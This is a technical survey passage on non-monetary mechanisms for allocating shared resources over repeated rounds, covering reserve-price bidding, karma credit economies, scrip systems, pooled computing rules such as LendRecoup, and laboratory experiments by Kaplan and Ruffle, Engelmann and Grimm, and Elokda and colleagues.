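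1. Whenever the item is free, each agent names a duration and a bid per round. A bid for a single round can be any size, but a bid for a longer booking must be at least r credits per round.
2. The highest bid per round wins. The winner pays its bid times the duration and keeps the item for that long.

Suppose r is 2 and an agent with 25 credits needs the item for three rounds. It bids 2 credits per round, and its only rival bids 1.5 for a single round. The agent wins and pays 6 credits to hold the item for all three rounds. If the rival had bid 2.1, the rival would have won and the agent's three-round need would have gone unmet.

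An agent's ideal utility is now what it would get per round if it had no competitors but could hold the item for at most a fraction α of the time. An agent may do best to leave part of its share unused, because a long, low-value booking could tie up the item when a better use arises.

The safe strategy is to bid exactly r for the bookings the agent would make if it were alone. With r = 2, this secures half of the agent's ideal utility, for the same reasons that a fixed bid of 2 did when every request lasted one round. Rivals could do more damage if they could reserve alternate rounds in advance, since that would leave no room for a two-round booking. The rules prevent this by requiring every booking to start in the current round.

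Choosing r involves the same tradeoff as choosing a fixed bid, and no other reserve price gives a better guarantee for agents with small shares. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent share and needs only single rounds, while its rivals book 20 rounds whenever the item is available. With no reserve price, the rivals can hold the agent to about 10 per cent of its ideal utility. With r = 2, the agent can get up to 57.5 per cent against the same tactic.

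Banerjee and colleagues also prove that no mechanism can guarantee every agent more than half when there are many agents and requests are long. In their example, needs are rare, each lasts k rounds, and each agent would use exactly its fair share if alone. With many agents, the item is idle for about k rounds before anyone needs it, then busy for k rounds, and any need that arises while it is busy is lost. The item is therefore in use only about half the time, even if the planner knows every agent's needs.

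For n agents with equal shares and very long requests, the limit in this example is n/(2n − 1), which is 2/3 for two agents and 0.53 for ten. With a reserve price of 2 − 1/n, the auction's guarantee equals this limit. The better guarantees for one-round requests, from 0.586 up to 1 − 1/e, therefore cannot hold in general for long requests.

The guarantee also needs more rounds to become useful. Its error, as a fraction of ideal utility, is of order k/(α√T), where k is now the longest possible request. With a share of 10 per cent and requests of up to ten rounds, k/(α√T) is 1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.1 after a million. The error also includes an unknown constant factor, which these figures omit.

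Dynamic max-min fairness gives the item to the requester with the fewest past wins relative to its share. Fikioris and colleagues recover its guarantee of one half for requests that last several rounds, but the planner must know the horizon and limit how many long requests each agent can win. The stronger guarantees for agents with small shares now require all agents to have the same known distribution, because the planner must adjust the limit to that distribution.

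### Requests that can wait

Suppose each agent in the running example wants the item only when its value is 5. Both agents want the item in a quarter of rounds, and neither wants it in another quarter. If requests do not carry over to later rounds, the planner can fill a request in 3/4 of rounds.

Now suppose an unmet need remains useful for exactly one more round, and the planner serves the oldest need first. When both agents want the item in the same round, the loser gets it in the next one. Half of all rounds then begin with a leftover need. The item goes unused only when there is no leftover need and no new one, which happens in 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of rounds. The planner therefore meets a need in 7/8 of rounds instead of 3/4, which raises each agent from 75 to 87.5 per cent of its ideal utility.

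In *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026) study a model in which n agents with equal shares each receive a job every round, with its value drawn afresh from the agent's own distribution. A single server can run one job per round, and each job left waiting then expires with probability δ. In the two-agent example, if δ is 1/2, the planner can meet a need in about 80 per cent of rounds.

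An agent's ideal utility is the value of its best 1/n of jobs, run without delay. When δ is 1, every unserved job is lost, and with many agents the planner can guarantee each about 63 per cent of its ideal utility. Lin and colleagues prove that this fraction never falls as δ decreases, and that it approaches 1 over long horizons as expiry becomes rare. High-value jobs arrive at an average of one per round, which equals the server's capacity. If jobs last long enough, those left over from busy periods keep the server working in quiet ones.

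The planner cannot achieve this by ignoring reports and choosing an agent at random, because an agent with a useful job in one round out of n would get at most a fraction 1/(nδ) of those jobs served. With 100 agents and δ = 0.1, this limit is 10 per cent.

The planner also cannot see the queues, so an agent could claim to have urgent jobs all the time. Lin and colleagues' mechanism discourages this with accounts between pairs of agents, an idea that descends from the same work as the accounts behind Csóka's guarantees. Each round works as follows:

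1. Each agent reports how many high-value jobs it has waiting. A job is high-value if it is in the top 1/n of that agent's own distribution.
2. The planner calculates how each report changes the number of high-value jobs that every other agent can expect to have served over the rest of the scheme. It records the change in an account for that pair of agents.
3. The planner picks an agent at random from those that reported at least one high-value job. That agent runs its best job.
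4. If an agent's reports have done too much total harm to any one other agent, the planner treats its later reports as zero until the account recovers.

As with Csóka's accounts, the harms and benefits from an honest agent's reports cancel out on average. But when jobs can wait, a report also affects later rounds, because the other agents' jobs stay in the queue longer.

The planner can simulate how honest agents' queues would develop without knowing the value distributions, because a new job is by definition high-value with probability 1/n. To estimate the effect of a report, it simulates the future twice with the same random events, once with the actual report and once with a report an honest agent might have made. It normally stops when the two sets of queues become identical, since they stay identical after that. The average computing time per round is of order n² and does not grow with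 the number of rounds.

An honest agent secures the largest fraction of its ideal utility that even a fully informed planner could guarantee every agent, minus a total loss of order √(nT), up to logarithmic factors. The limit on each account must be of order √(T/n) so that honest agents rarely reach it by chance. Each of the n − 1 rivals can do about that much harm before the planner starts to ignore its reports, so the total loss is of order n × √(T/n) = √(nT).

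Suppose there are ten agents and an agent's high-value jobs are worth 1 each. Over 10,000 rounds, its ideal total is 1,000 and √(nT) is about 316. Over a million rounds, its ideal total is 100,000 and √(nT) is about 3,160. As before, the guarantee is informative only over long horizons, especially since the √(nT) figures leave out constants and logarithms.

Robust guarantees therefore still hold when requests can wait, and the 1 − 1/e upper bound no longer applies. But honest reporting may not be an equilibrium. Suppose an agent has a useful job only half as often as its share allows. If it honestly reports its top 1/n of jobs, it includes some worthless ones. If it leaves these out, the other agents clear their queues sooner, and more of its useful jobs get served.

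### Values that persist

Guo and Hörner find that the planner does worse when an agent's need today makes a need tomorrow more likely, even though being able to compare reports across rounds might seem to make lying harder. Their model has one agent, and supplying the item costs the planner c each time. The agent's value is either high (h) or low (l), with c between them, so the planner should supply the item only when the value is high, but the agent wants it every time. The value follows a two-state Markov chain, so the chance of a high value next round depends only on the current value.

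The best mechanism entitles the agent to a certain number of items in a row. Claiming an item reduces that number by one. If the agent passes, the planner adds just enough items to the end of the entitlement to make a low-value agent indifferent between claiming and passing. The planner adds them at the end because a low value today is weak evidence about the agent's value far in the future.

At first, the agent claims the item when its value is high and passes when it is low, so the allocation is efficient. Eventually, though, either a long run of high values exhausts the agent's entitlement and the agent never gets the item again, or a long run of low values makes the entitlement unlimited and the agent gets the item in every round from then on.

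Even when values are independent across rounds, the agent ends up either permanently with the item or permanently without it. In that case, the odds of ending up without it are (c − l)/l to (h − c)/h, where h and l are the high and low values and c is the cost. With values of 5 and 1 and a cost of 3, the odds are 5 to 1, however patient the agent is. If both values are equally likely, the first-best allocation yields a net value of 1 per round. Either permanent outcome yields zero, because the item's average value equals its cost.

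A two-round example from Guo and Hörner illustrates the effect of persistence. The agent's value is 3 or 1 with equal probability in the first round, and stays the same in the second round with probability κ. The item costs 2.25. The planner can offer a quota of one item, usable in either round. A better mechanism offers today's item together with a chance of getting tomorrow's if the agent passes. The table shows the planner's expected total value, net of cost. The first-best is 0.75.

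| Chance that the value stays the same (κ) | Quota of one item | Best mechanism | Chance of tomorrow's item after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 62.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 (no offer) | 0.07 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0 (no offer) | 0 (no offer) | – |

When values persist, an agent with a low value this round expects to value the next round's item less, so the planner must offer it a higher chance of getting that item. The agent is also more likely to value the item at only 1 when it arrives. When persistence κ exceeds 6/7, the planner does best to supply nothing.

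In *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, Guo and Hörner (2015) prove for a continuous-time version that greater persistence always reduces the planner's payoff. If the value never changes, the planner can't use future items as an incentive and must either always supply the item or never supply it. The agent may gain or lose from persistence, depending on which of these the planner would choose.

The harm comes from values staying similar across rounds, not from their being predictable. If the value alternated between high and low every round, the planner could let the agent choose between all the odd rounds and all the even ones. A sufficiently patient agent would choose the rounds when its value is high, which gives the first-best allocation.

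Patience still narrows the welfare gap when values persist. In the continuous-time model, the gap shrinks in proportion to the agent's discount rate. This matches the order 1 − γ that promise-based mechanisms achieved with independent continuous values. For several agents whose values follow Markov chains, Guo and Hörner cite a 2013 result by Escobar and Toikka that approximate efficiency is achievable as discounting vanishes. The exact best mechanism is known only for Guo and Hörner's case of one agent with two values, and they see little hope of a formula for more values.

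Persistence also weakens protection against hostile rivals. The earlier guarantees relied on rivals being unable to tell which rounds an agent wanted. When values persist, an agent's request in one round helps rivals predict whether it will want the item in the next, so they can block the rounds when it values the item highly and leave it the rounds when it doesn't.

Fikioris and colleagues study dynamic max-min fairness and measure persistence with a parameter d, which is 1 when values are independent across rounds and lower when they are more persistent. No strategy can guarantee an agent more than d/(1 + d) of its ideal utility in every case. This limit is one half at d = 1 and about 9 per cent at d = 0.1. An agent that requests its full share of rounds may get only a fraction of order d². It can raise this to order d by requesting less often, which gives rivals less information about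 when it will value the item highly.

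## Computed and simulated play with credits that circulate

In most of the credit schemes described so far, the planner destroys the credits that winners spend, so the supply shrinks and a good bid depends on how many rounds are left.

The planner can avoid this by redistributing the credits that winners spend among the agents. The total number of credits then stays constant, and if the scheme has no fixed end, an agent with 12 credits faces the same choice in round 1,000 as in round 10. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), which reports an experiment with human players, describes such schemes as closed economies that particularly suit infinitely repeated allocation. The best bid still depends on an agent's own balance and on everyone else's, and there is rarely a formula for it, so researchers compute it numerically.

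### The karma mechanism

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, study a large population of agents, such as the users of a ride-hailing service. Each agent has a private balance of credits, called karma. A round works as follows:

1. Two agents, drawn at random from the population, compete for an item.
2. Each submits a sealed bid, which is a whole number between zero and its balance.
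3. The higher bid wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The winner pays its bid. In one version, called "pay bid to peer", the payment goes to the loser. In another, "pay bid to society", the planner shares it among the whole population.

Suppose two agents with 10 credits each bid 4 and 1. If the winner pays its bid to the loser, their balances become 6 and 14. If the winner pays its bid to society, their balances are 6 and 10 before the planner redistributes the payments. If the payments average 1.5 credits per agent, a randomly chosen half of the population receive 1 credit each and the other half receive 2 each.

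### A policy and a distribution of balances

Elokda and colleagues look for a stationary Nash equilibrium, which consists of a bidding policy and a distribution of balances. The policy specifies a bid, or a random choice among bids, for every combination of urgency and balance. The distribution gives the fraction of agents at each combination. Together they must meet two conditions:

- No agent can gain by changing its policy, given the bids it can expect from others.
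- If everyone follows the policy, the distribution stays the same from one round to the next.

An agent that loses bears a cost equal to its urgency u, which plays the role of its value for the item. It chooses the bid b that maximises

−u × (chance of losing with bid b) + γ × (expected future utility from its next urgency and balance).

To find an equilibrium, the researchers start by guessing the policy and the distribution. They work out how often an opponent would make each bid, calculate what every possible bid is worth, and shift the policy partway towards the best bids. They then move the balances forward by one step and repeat until neither the policy nor the distribution changes.

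Elokda and colleagues prove that at least one stationary equilibrium exists for every average balance. The proof assumes a population so large that no single agent affects the distribution. It remains open whether there is only one equilibrium and whether agents would learn to play it.

### The running example with circulating credits

The running example is simple enough to solve by hand if agents care equally about all future rounds. When a large population of these agents plays the version in which winners give credits to losers, there is a stationary equilibrium in which an agent bids 1 if its value is 5 and it has any credits, and 0 otherwise.

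Whichever bid the other agent makes, bidding 1 instead of 0 raises an agent's chance of winning by 1/2 and lowers its credit balance by one on average. As before, that extra chance is worth 2.5 when the agent values the item at 5, and 0.5 when it values the item at 1. A credit is worth 2.5 to the agent, because it can always spend the credit later in a round worth 5. The agent therefore has no reason to spend credits in low-value rounds or to hold them back in high-value ones.

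This policy loses value only when an agent with value 5 has no credits and meets an agent with value 1. A coin toss then decides, which loses 2 on average. Half of all rounds pair a high value with a low one, so the welfare gap equals the fraction z of agents with no credits. If the average balance is K, the steady flow of credits between agents implies

(1 − z)(3 + z) = 4Kz.

| Average balance (K) | Agents with no credits | Total value per round |
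|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 3.54 |
| 3 | 21% | 3.79 |
| 10 | 7% | 3.93 |
| 30 | 2.5% | 3.98 |

At the other extreme, agents who care only about the current round bid everything they have. Elokda and colleagues show that if credits pass from winners to losers, one agent then holds all the credits at any given time. Coin tosses decide who wins among the others, so the total in the running example is only 3, as under a lottery.

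Between these extremes, the simple policy is no longer optimal. With γ = 0.98, a credit that an agent won't need for more than 80 rounds is worth less than 0.5 today, so an agent with a large balance would rather spend it in a round worth 1. Its best bid then depends on its exact balance, and finding it requires a computer.

### Patient and impatient agents

In the main case that Elokda and colleagues compute, agents usually have an urgency of 1 and occasionally one of 10. They often know in advance that their urgency will be high, as when they learn the day before that they have to reach the airport. Urgency therefore follows a Markov process, and values are not i.i.d.

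With γ = 0.98 and an average of 10 credits, agents bid sparingly and raise their bids when their need is urgent. An agent short of credits when the warning comes bids zero to save credits for the urgent day. A theorem about the limit as γ approaches 1 does not describe agents' behavior in this detail.

The researchers then simulated 200 agents, each of whom competed 1,000 times, at a range of discount factors. At γ = 0.7, with winners paying losers, many agents had too few credits when their need was urgent and lost to opponents who hardly needed the item. More patient agents saved more, and the total value came close to the first-best under both payment rules. Paying society worked better at every level of patience, because even agents who had just spent heavily received new credits, but the difference was small when agents were patient.

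Elokda and colleagues measure fairness by how much agents differ in the fraction of competitions they win. Coin tosses alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 competitions. When patient agents used karma, their win rates ended up much closer together than under first-best allocation, because an agent that had lost often could bid more. This advantage disappeared at exactly γ = 1. Urgent agents then bid 1 however many credits they had, as in the running example, so a large balance no longer helped an agent catch up.

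When half of the agents had a γ of 0.7 and the other half 0.99, the second, more patient half accumulated more credits and won more often. A tax on balances largely removed this advantage. The tax took 0.005k² credits from an agent with k credits, which is half a credit at a balance of 10 and two credits at 20, and the planner shared the proceeds equally.

The mechanism does not give more items to agents who need them more often. The table shows how often agents win when some have an urgent need 10 per cent of the time and others 50 per cent, and winners give credits to society.

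| Agents who are often urgent | Rarely urgent agents, karma | Often urgent agents, karma | Rarely urgent agents, first-best | Often urgent agents, first-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the population | 50.7% | 43.6% | 48% | 68% |
| 50% of the population | 53.8% | 46.2% | 40% | 60% |

The planner gives every agent the same number of credits, and in a steady state each agent spends what it receives. Agents who win less often therefore spend more credits per win. Elokda and colleagues consider this fair because nobody gains access by having more urgent days. However, if some agents really do have urgent days more often, the population loses value compared with the first-best.

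*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* defends this outcome with a different measure, Nash welfare, the product of the agents' long-run utilities. Multiplying one agent's utilities by ten multiplies the product for every allocation by ten, so the units do not affect which allocation is best. The paper proves that karma equilibria maximise Nash welfare under certain conditions.

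These computations cover patience levels real agents might have, but only for the urgency patterns the researchers chose. A different distribution of values could produce different bids and a larger loss. The computed agents also know how everyone else bids and solve a long planning problem without mistakes, which real people may not do.

### Scrip systems and the supply of credits

The number of credits matters even more when prices are fixed. In a scrip system, participants pay one another for services in an artificial currency. In *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks*, Friedman, Halpern and Kash (2006) analysed such a system for networks in which some users take services without providing any, and found that efficiency depends on the ratio of scrip to agents. Scrip circulates much as karma does when winners pay losers, although providing a service takes effort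 or resources, whereas an agent that gives up an item only loses the use of it.

Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, explain why the supply of scrip matters. In each round of their model, one random agent wants a service that costs one unit of scrip. Other agents decide whether to volunteer, and one volunteer does the work and earns the unit. An agent does best, at least approximately, by volunteering only when its balance is below some threshold, because it works to avoid running out of scrip and would rather put off the effort when it has plenty.

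An agent that is as likely to earn scrip as to spend it, and that stops working once it holds k units, can pay for k/(k + 1) of its requests. This is 80 per cent when k is 4 and 90 per cent when k is 9. Adding scrip leaves fewer agents with nothing to spend, so more trades happen.

If the supply of scrip passes a critical point, though, the system crashes. Agents have more scrip than they want to hold, so nobody will work for another unit and all trade stops. In one computed example with 10,000 agents, the system crashed between 10.25 and 10.5 units per agent, just above the most efficient level. If a fifth of the agents each created one false identity to get more work, the system had already crashed at 9.5 units. A planner who aims for the most efficient supply therefore has little room for error.

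A babysitting cooperative in Washington, D.C., had both problems. At first it issued too few coupons, and couples stayed at home to save them. Issuing more coupons revived the exchange, but eventually couples had so many that they no longer wanted to babysit.

Hoarders, who collect scrip for its own sake, take it out of circulation and leave other agents short, but the planner can compensate by issuing more. Hoarders also prevent a complete crash, because they are always willing to work for another unit. Altruists, who work without payment, have the same effect as extra scrip. A few help everyone, but too many leave the other agents with no reason to work.

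Johnson, Simchi-Levi and Sun, in *Analyzing Scrip Systems*, study a planner who chooses the provider instead of drawing a volunteer at random. They prove that choosing the agent with the least scrip maximises total utility for any given supply, because it keeps balances as even as possible. If a service is worth at least N/γ times what it costs to provide, where N is the number of agents, any amount of scrip will work (for five agents with γ = 0.95, the ratio is 5.3). With less patience or smaller benefits, some agents may prefer to leave if the supply exceeds a certain limit.

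Johnson and colleagues can allow more scrip because their agents refuse to serve anyone who has refused to work. An agent with a large balance therefore keeps working to avoid exclusion, while in the model of Kash and colleagues it can simply stop. The threat works only if the others can see who refused and the scheme has no known end. If the end were known, nobody would work in the last round for scrip that is about to become worthless, so nobody would work in the round before either, and by the same reasoning trade would never start.

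Karma is less vulnerable to a crash, because agents can raise their bids when credits are plentiful. Kash and colleagues expect flexible prices to cause inflation instead of a collapse in their setting, although they warn of speculation and booms and busts. Giving up an item also requires no work, so even if karma became worthless, the planner could still allocate items by lottery.

### Pools to which agents contribute

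In shared computing, agents often contribute machines to a common pool and expect something in return. Vuppalapati and colleagues (2023) designed a credit system for such pools and also called it Karma, but it has no auction. According to *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026), the system guarantees each agent a fixed fraction of its contribution and gives the remaining capacity first to the agents who have received the least so far. Agents earn credits when others use their spare capacity and lose credits when they borrow.

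The system addresses a weakness of static max-min fairness, which divides each round's capacity as evenly as demand allows, regardless of what each agent received in earlier rounds. Suppose three agents each contribute one unit per round. Two of them want 2 units in each of three rounds, while the third wants nothing until the last round, when it wants 6. Under the static rule, the first two agents receive 4 units each over the three rounds and the third receives 1.

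Zahedi and Freeman's LendRecoup rule gives an agent one credit for every unit it lends. By the last round, the third agent has two credits and can claim three units, its own contribution plus the two it lent. All three agents end up with three units each.

The planner may want such a rule to be Pareto efficient and strategy-proof (no agent ever gains by lying), and to guarantee that no agent does worse by joining the pool than by using its own machines. *Dynamic Proportional Sharing* (Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues, 2018) proves that if agents get some smaller value from units beyond their demand, no rule that allocates without knowing future demand can combine efficiency with either of the other two properties. If extra units are worthless, the static rule has all three.

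A case with two agents shows why efficiency conflicts with the guarantee. Each agent contributes one unit per round. In the first round, a unit is worth 1 to the first agent and 5 to the second, and in the next round these values are reversed. Using only its own unit, each agent would get 6 in total. If each agent lent its unit to the other in the round when the other valued it more, each would get 10.

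But the planner does not know in the first round that the values will reverse. To ensure that the first agent is never worse off, it must leave that agent with at least one unit. To be efficient, the planner must then give both units to the first agent in the next round, because otherwise both agents could have gained by trading units across the two rounds. The second agent ends up with at most 5, less than it would have had alone.

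The guarantee in this argument must hold after every round and for every possible sequence of demands. With i.i.d. values, a lender can expect to need the item itself eventually, so a rule can still be nearly efficient and leave agents better off on average over many rounds. In simulations by Freeman and colleagues, a lending rule gave every agent at least 98 per cent of the utility it would have had alone.

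Zahedi and Freeman prove a further limit. Even when extra units are worthless, no rule that treats agents alike can be efficient, strategy-proof and credit fair, which means giving agents priority in recovering what they have lent. In their example, an agent lends a unit to another agent in the first round by hiding its own need for it. The lender recovers more later, which raises its total over five rounds from 4 units to 4.5.

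They also compared four rules in 50 simulations, each with 50 agents and 500 rounds. The demands came from 2011 records of a Google computing cluster, and each agent contributed its average demand. The fairness ratio in the table is the lowest utility divided by the highest, after adjusting for contributions, so 1 would mean perfect equality.

| Rule | Agents worse off than alone | Worst agent's utility relative to being alone | Fairness ratio |
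|---|---|---|---|
| Static max-min fairness | 0% | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| LendRecoup | 0% | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Dynamic max-min fairness | 35.8% | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Karma (Vuppalapati and colleagues) | 36.5% | 0.96 | 0.39 |

All four rules produced the same total utility and differed only in how they divided it among agents. Dynamic max-min fairness and the Karma of Vuppalapati and colleagues divided it most equally, but left more than a third of agents slightly worse off than if they had kept their own machines. LendRecoup prevented such losses and divided utility more evenly than the static rule.

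Unlike the equilibrium computations for the auction of Elokda and colleagues, these simulations assume that agents report their demand honestly. Three of the four rules can reward lying, and the table does not show how they would perform if agents lied when it benefited them.

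## Laboratory experiments with human players

Three experiments tested how people share items without payments. The experimenters knew how much each item was worth to each subject because they drew the values at random and paid subjects according to what they won.

### Pairs without a planner

Kaplan and Ruffle (2012), in *Which Way to Cooperate*, studied how people share when nobody sets the rules. Subjects at Ben-Gurion University in Israel played in fixed pairs for 80 rounds and could not communicate. In each round, each subject privately learned their own whole number from 1 to 5, with all five equally likely, and then chose whether to enter or stay out. A subject who entered alone earned that number of points. If both entered, each earned a third of their own number. Staying out earned nothing.

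In a single round, a subject always earns more by entering than by staying out. But if both subjects always enter, the pair averages 2 points per round, because competing for the item destroys a third of its value. Allocating the item by lot would give the pair an average of 3 points, and the first-best allocation would give 3.8.

Pairs can do better by taking turns, which yields 3. Or each subject can use a cutoff and enter only when their number is high enough. The best cutoff for both to use is 3, so they enter on 3, 4 or 5, which yields 2.88. Both subjects then stay out in 16 per cent of rounds, wasting the item, and both enter in 36 per cent. Kaplan and Ruffle chose the numbers so that turn-taking and cutoffs would pay almost the same, then observed which one subjects used.

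In one treatment, 62 subjects saw their partner's number after each round, while another 62 subjects, in a second treatment, never saw it. The researchers later repeated both treatments with new subjects and added 100 to every number. The table shows the type of strategy that best fits each subject's decisions in rounds 11 to 70.

| Values | Partner's past values | Cutoff | Always enter | Taking turns |
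|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Shown | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| 1 to 5 | Hidden | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| 101 to 105 | Shown | 3% | 23% | 73% |
| 101 to 105 | Hidden | 6% | 31% | 64% |

When values ranged from 1 to 5, most subjects used a cutoff, entering only if their value was high enough. The best cutoff was the most common strategy in both treatments, but the share of subjects using it fell from 62 to 39 per cent when they couldn't see their partner's values. Many of the others also entered when their value was 2.

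Many subjects used cutoffs, staying out when their numbers were low, even when those numbers were hidden from their partners. This is surprising because Kaplan and Ruffle prove that a fixed cutoff cannot be an equilibrium when numbers are hidden, even if the game never ends, since a partner can't tell whether a player who enters really drew a high number.

Despite their restraint, pairs earned less than the 3 points per round that a planner could have expected from a simple rotation. They averaged about 2.7 points when they could see each other's past numbers and 2.6 when they could not.

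### Why the spread of values matters

Adding 100 to every number changed behaviour almost completely, and the running example shows why. If two agents with values of 5 or 1 entered this game only when their value was 5, they would average 3.33 per round, compared with 3 from taking turns. With values of 105 or 101, entering only on 105 would average 70, compared with 103 from taking turns.

Knowing who values the item more could raise the total by the same amount in both cases, at most 1 point per round over turn-taking. But with the higher values, a round wastes more than 100 points if nobody enters and about a third of the item's value if both enter. Players who use cutoffs risk both kinds of waste, which turn-taking avoids.

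In Kaplan and Ruffle's game, turn-taking yields 79 per cent of the first-best when values range from 1 to 5, and 99 per cent when they range from 101 to 105. The best cutoff strategy yields about three-quarters in both cases.

This does not explain why so few people took turns in the original game, where turn-taking paid slightly more. Kaplan and Ruffle offer two reasons. First, a subject can adopt a cutoff alone, but turn-taking needs both players, and several subjects gave it up when their partners did not respond. Second, cooperating through a cutoff sacrifices little, because a subject stays out only when the item is worth little to them.

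The higher values removed the second advantage but also raised the benefit of turn-taking over the best cutoff from 4 per cent to 33 per cent, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed to the switch. Most people in the experiment could coordinate on turns without talking when enough was at stake.

Subjects coordinated more quickly when they could see past numbers, because these helped show whether a partner was using a cutoff. A partner who stayed out on 105 and then entered on 101, for example, clearly was not. The rate of staying out settled by round 17, at about 40 per cent, whereas it took until round 40 to settle when numbers were hidden. In the last round, the rate fell to between 5 and 7 per cent, which suggests that many subjects had been cooperating partly for the sake of later rounds.

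### A quota of twenty claims

In *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, Engelmann and Grimm (2012) tested Jackson and Sonnenschein's quota mechanism at Royal Holloway and concluded that it captured nearly all the achievable gains. Their 2008 working paper gives the detailed results.

Pairs of subjects chose jointly between two versions of a fictitious project, and the two subjects always preferred different versions. The subject whose preferred version was chosen received 60 pence or 30 pence, with equal probability, and the other received nothing. Each subject knew their own stakes and reported "high" or "low". The subject with the higher report got their preferred version, and a coin toss settled ties.

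Exactly one person in each pair got paid, so the payoffs were the same as if a planner had awarded an item to one of two agents. The main difference is that a project always went ahead, whereas a planner can leave an item unused. People may also feel differently about exaggerating when they dispute a shared project than when they request an item, but the experiment did not test this.

The quota treatment had 24 subjects, who met a new random partner in each of 40 rounds and could report "high" at most 20 times. Another 24 subjects played without a quota. They reported only 7 per cent of their low values truthfully, and half of them reported "high" in every round.

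A lottery would pay an average of 45 pence per project, and the first-best would pay 52.5 pence. Subjects closed about 74 per cent of this gap with the quota, averaging roughly 50.6 pence, and about 5 per cent without it.

Engelmann and Grimm compare these results with a prediction of nearly full efficiency, but even perfect players would close only about 87 per cent of the gap in 40 rounds, because the number of high values a subject draws differs from the quota by 2.5 on average. Real subjects therefore achieved about 85 per cent of what was possible under the quota.

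Most of the subjects' errors were voluntary. They reported 85 per cent of their high values and 86 per cent of their low values truthfully. Both figures rise to only 89 per cent without the rounds in which the quota forced a false report or left claims to spare. Some subjects who had many high values early on began saving claims because they feared running out, which has no benefit when there are only two values. Only 4 of the 24 subjects told the truth whenever the quota gave them reason to.

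Because subjects met different partners, the 24 people in each treatment count as only three independent groups. All three quota groups closed at least 72 per cent of the gap, but with so few groups, even a perfect separation between treatments gives a p-value of 0.10.

### Why some pairs could not manage without a quota

Engelmann and Grimm also tested whether people could restrain themselves without a quota. Eight fixed pairs played for 40 rounds and could see the full history of each other's reports, but closed only 10 per cent of the gap. Three further treatments tried to make cooperation easier:

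- Seven pairs learned each other's true values after every round. They closed only 5 per cent of the gap. Some subjects reported "high" from then on after seeing a single lie.
- Seven pairs decided on four projects at a time, which made "two high reports out of four" an obvious rule. They closed 13 per cent.
- In seven groups of four, subjects chose their own partners. They closed 24 per cent.

Choosing partners helped because two people who understood the benefits of honesty could find each other. In three of the seven groups, two relatively honest subjects consistently chose each other. Leaving a partner was also a clear punishment, whereas a "high" report could be either retaliation or the truth. Even so, partner choice achieved only a third of the improvement that the quota did.

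Kaplan and Ruffle's pairs cooperated much more, perhaps because they had more to gain from it. In their original game, a pair that uses the best cutoff earns 44 per cent more than a pair that always enters. In Engelmann and Grimm's game, a pair that always tells the truth earns only 17 per cent more than a pair that always exaggerates. The temptation to exploit a cooperative partner is similar in the two games, at 25 per cent and 29 per cent.

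Engelmann and Grimm suggest that their subjects may not have tried hard to cooperate because the outcome without cooperation was acceptable. When everyone exaggerates in their game, a coin toss still gives someone the full value of the item, whereas in Kaplan and Ruffle's game part of the value is lost. Settling ties by lottery therefore limits the damage from exaggeration, but it also gives people less reason to hold back when no quota forces them to.

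### Bidding with circulating credits

In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani, Dörfler and Nax tested whether people could manage a budget of credits without fixed quotas. They recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into 20 groups of 20.

Each subject started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. In each of 50 rounds, the software paired the members of a group at random, and each had 10 seconds to bid. The higher bidder won and paid the bid, which the software shared among the whole group. Subjects knew how values were distributed but not their opponent's value or balance. Subjects with a higher total value earned more money, and the average was $9.61.

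In half of the groups, players had the values of the running example, 1 or 5 with equal probability. In the other half, values were 9 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise, so the average value was 3 in both halves. Within each half, players in five groups could bid any whole number up to their balance, and players in five could bid only zero or half their balance.

The table shows how much each treatment raised total value above what random allocation would have produced.

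| Values | Allowed bids | Lowest and highest group gain | Average gain | Gain under the first-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | Zero or half the balance | 2.1% and 9.7% | 5.1% | 33% |
| 1 or 5 | Any amount | 0.8% and 9.1% | 5.4% | 33% |
| 1 or 9 | Zero or half the balance | 3.3% and 17.3% | 10.7% | 50% |
| 1 or 9 | Any amount | −0.9% and 13.5% | 8.3% | 50% |

Karma beat random allocation in 19 of the 20 groups, but the gains were small. In the running example, the total value rose from 3 per round to about 3.16, while the computed equilibrium yields almost 4. Subjects captured about 16 per cent of the possible gain with values of 1 or 5, and about 19 per cent with values of 1 or 9. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that karma would come within 10 per cent of the most efficient allocation, but no group came that close.

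### Who gained from karma

The paper reports that 90 per cent of participants did better under karma than under random allocation. To get this figure, the researchers sorted participants by how much they gained and compared each tenth with the corresponding tenth in simulations of random allocation. Every tenth except the lowest did better under karma.

However, fewer than 90 per cent of individuals scored more than they could have expected from coin tosses. In the third-lowest tenth, for example, the median participant scored 2 per cent less than this expected score. The corresponding tenth under random allocation scored 13 per cent less, because some people are unlucky in any lottery. Karma improved the results of unlucky participants without necessarily bringing them up to the average of a lottery. Compared with a rule that gave priority to whoever had won less often, karma did better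 for 80 per cent of the ranking.

Most of the 23 people who stopped playing were in the lowest tenth. The software kept bidding zero for them, so they rarely won. Excluding them from the analysis makes karma's gain much larger, raising it from 2 per cent to 17 per cent in one group. But much of that increase comes from items that active players won against people who had stopped playing, so it is weak evidence that bids directed items to the people who valued them most.

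### How people bid

The most common mistake was bidding too much when the item was worth little. The median bid was 3 credits in low-value rounds and 4 in high-value rounds, so bids were only a weak signal of need. The best-performing tenth of participants bid close to the computed equilibrium for patient agents, while the worst-performing tenth bid about the same whatever the item was worth. The researchers had to exclude about a tenth of the bids because of a recording fault, and this may make average bids look slightly too high.

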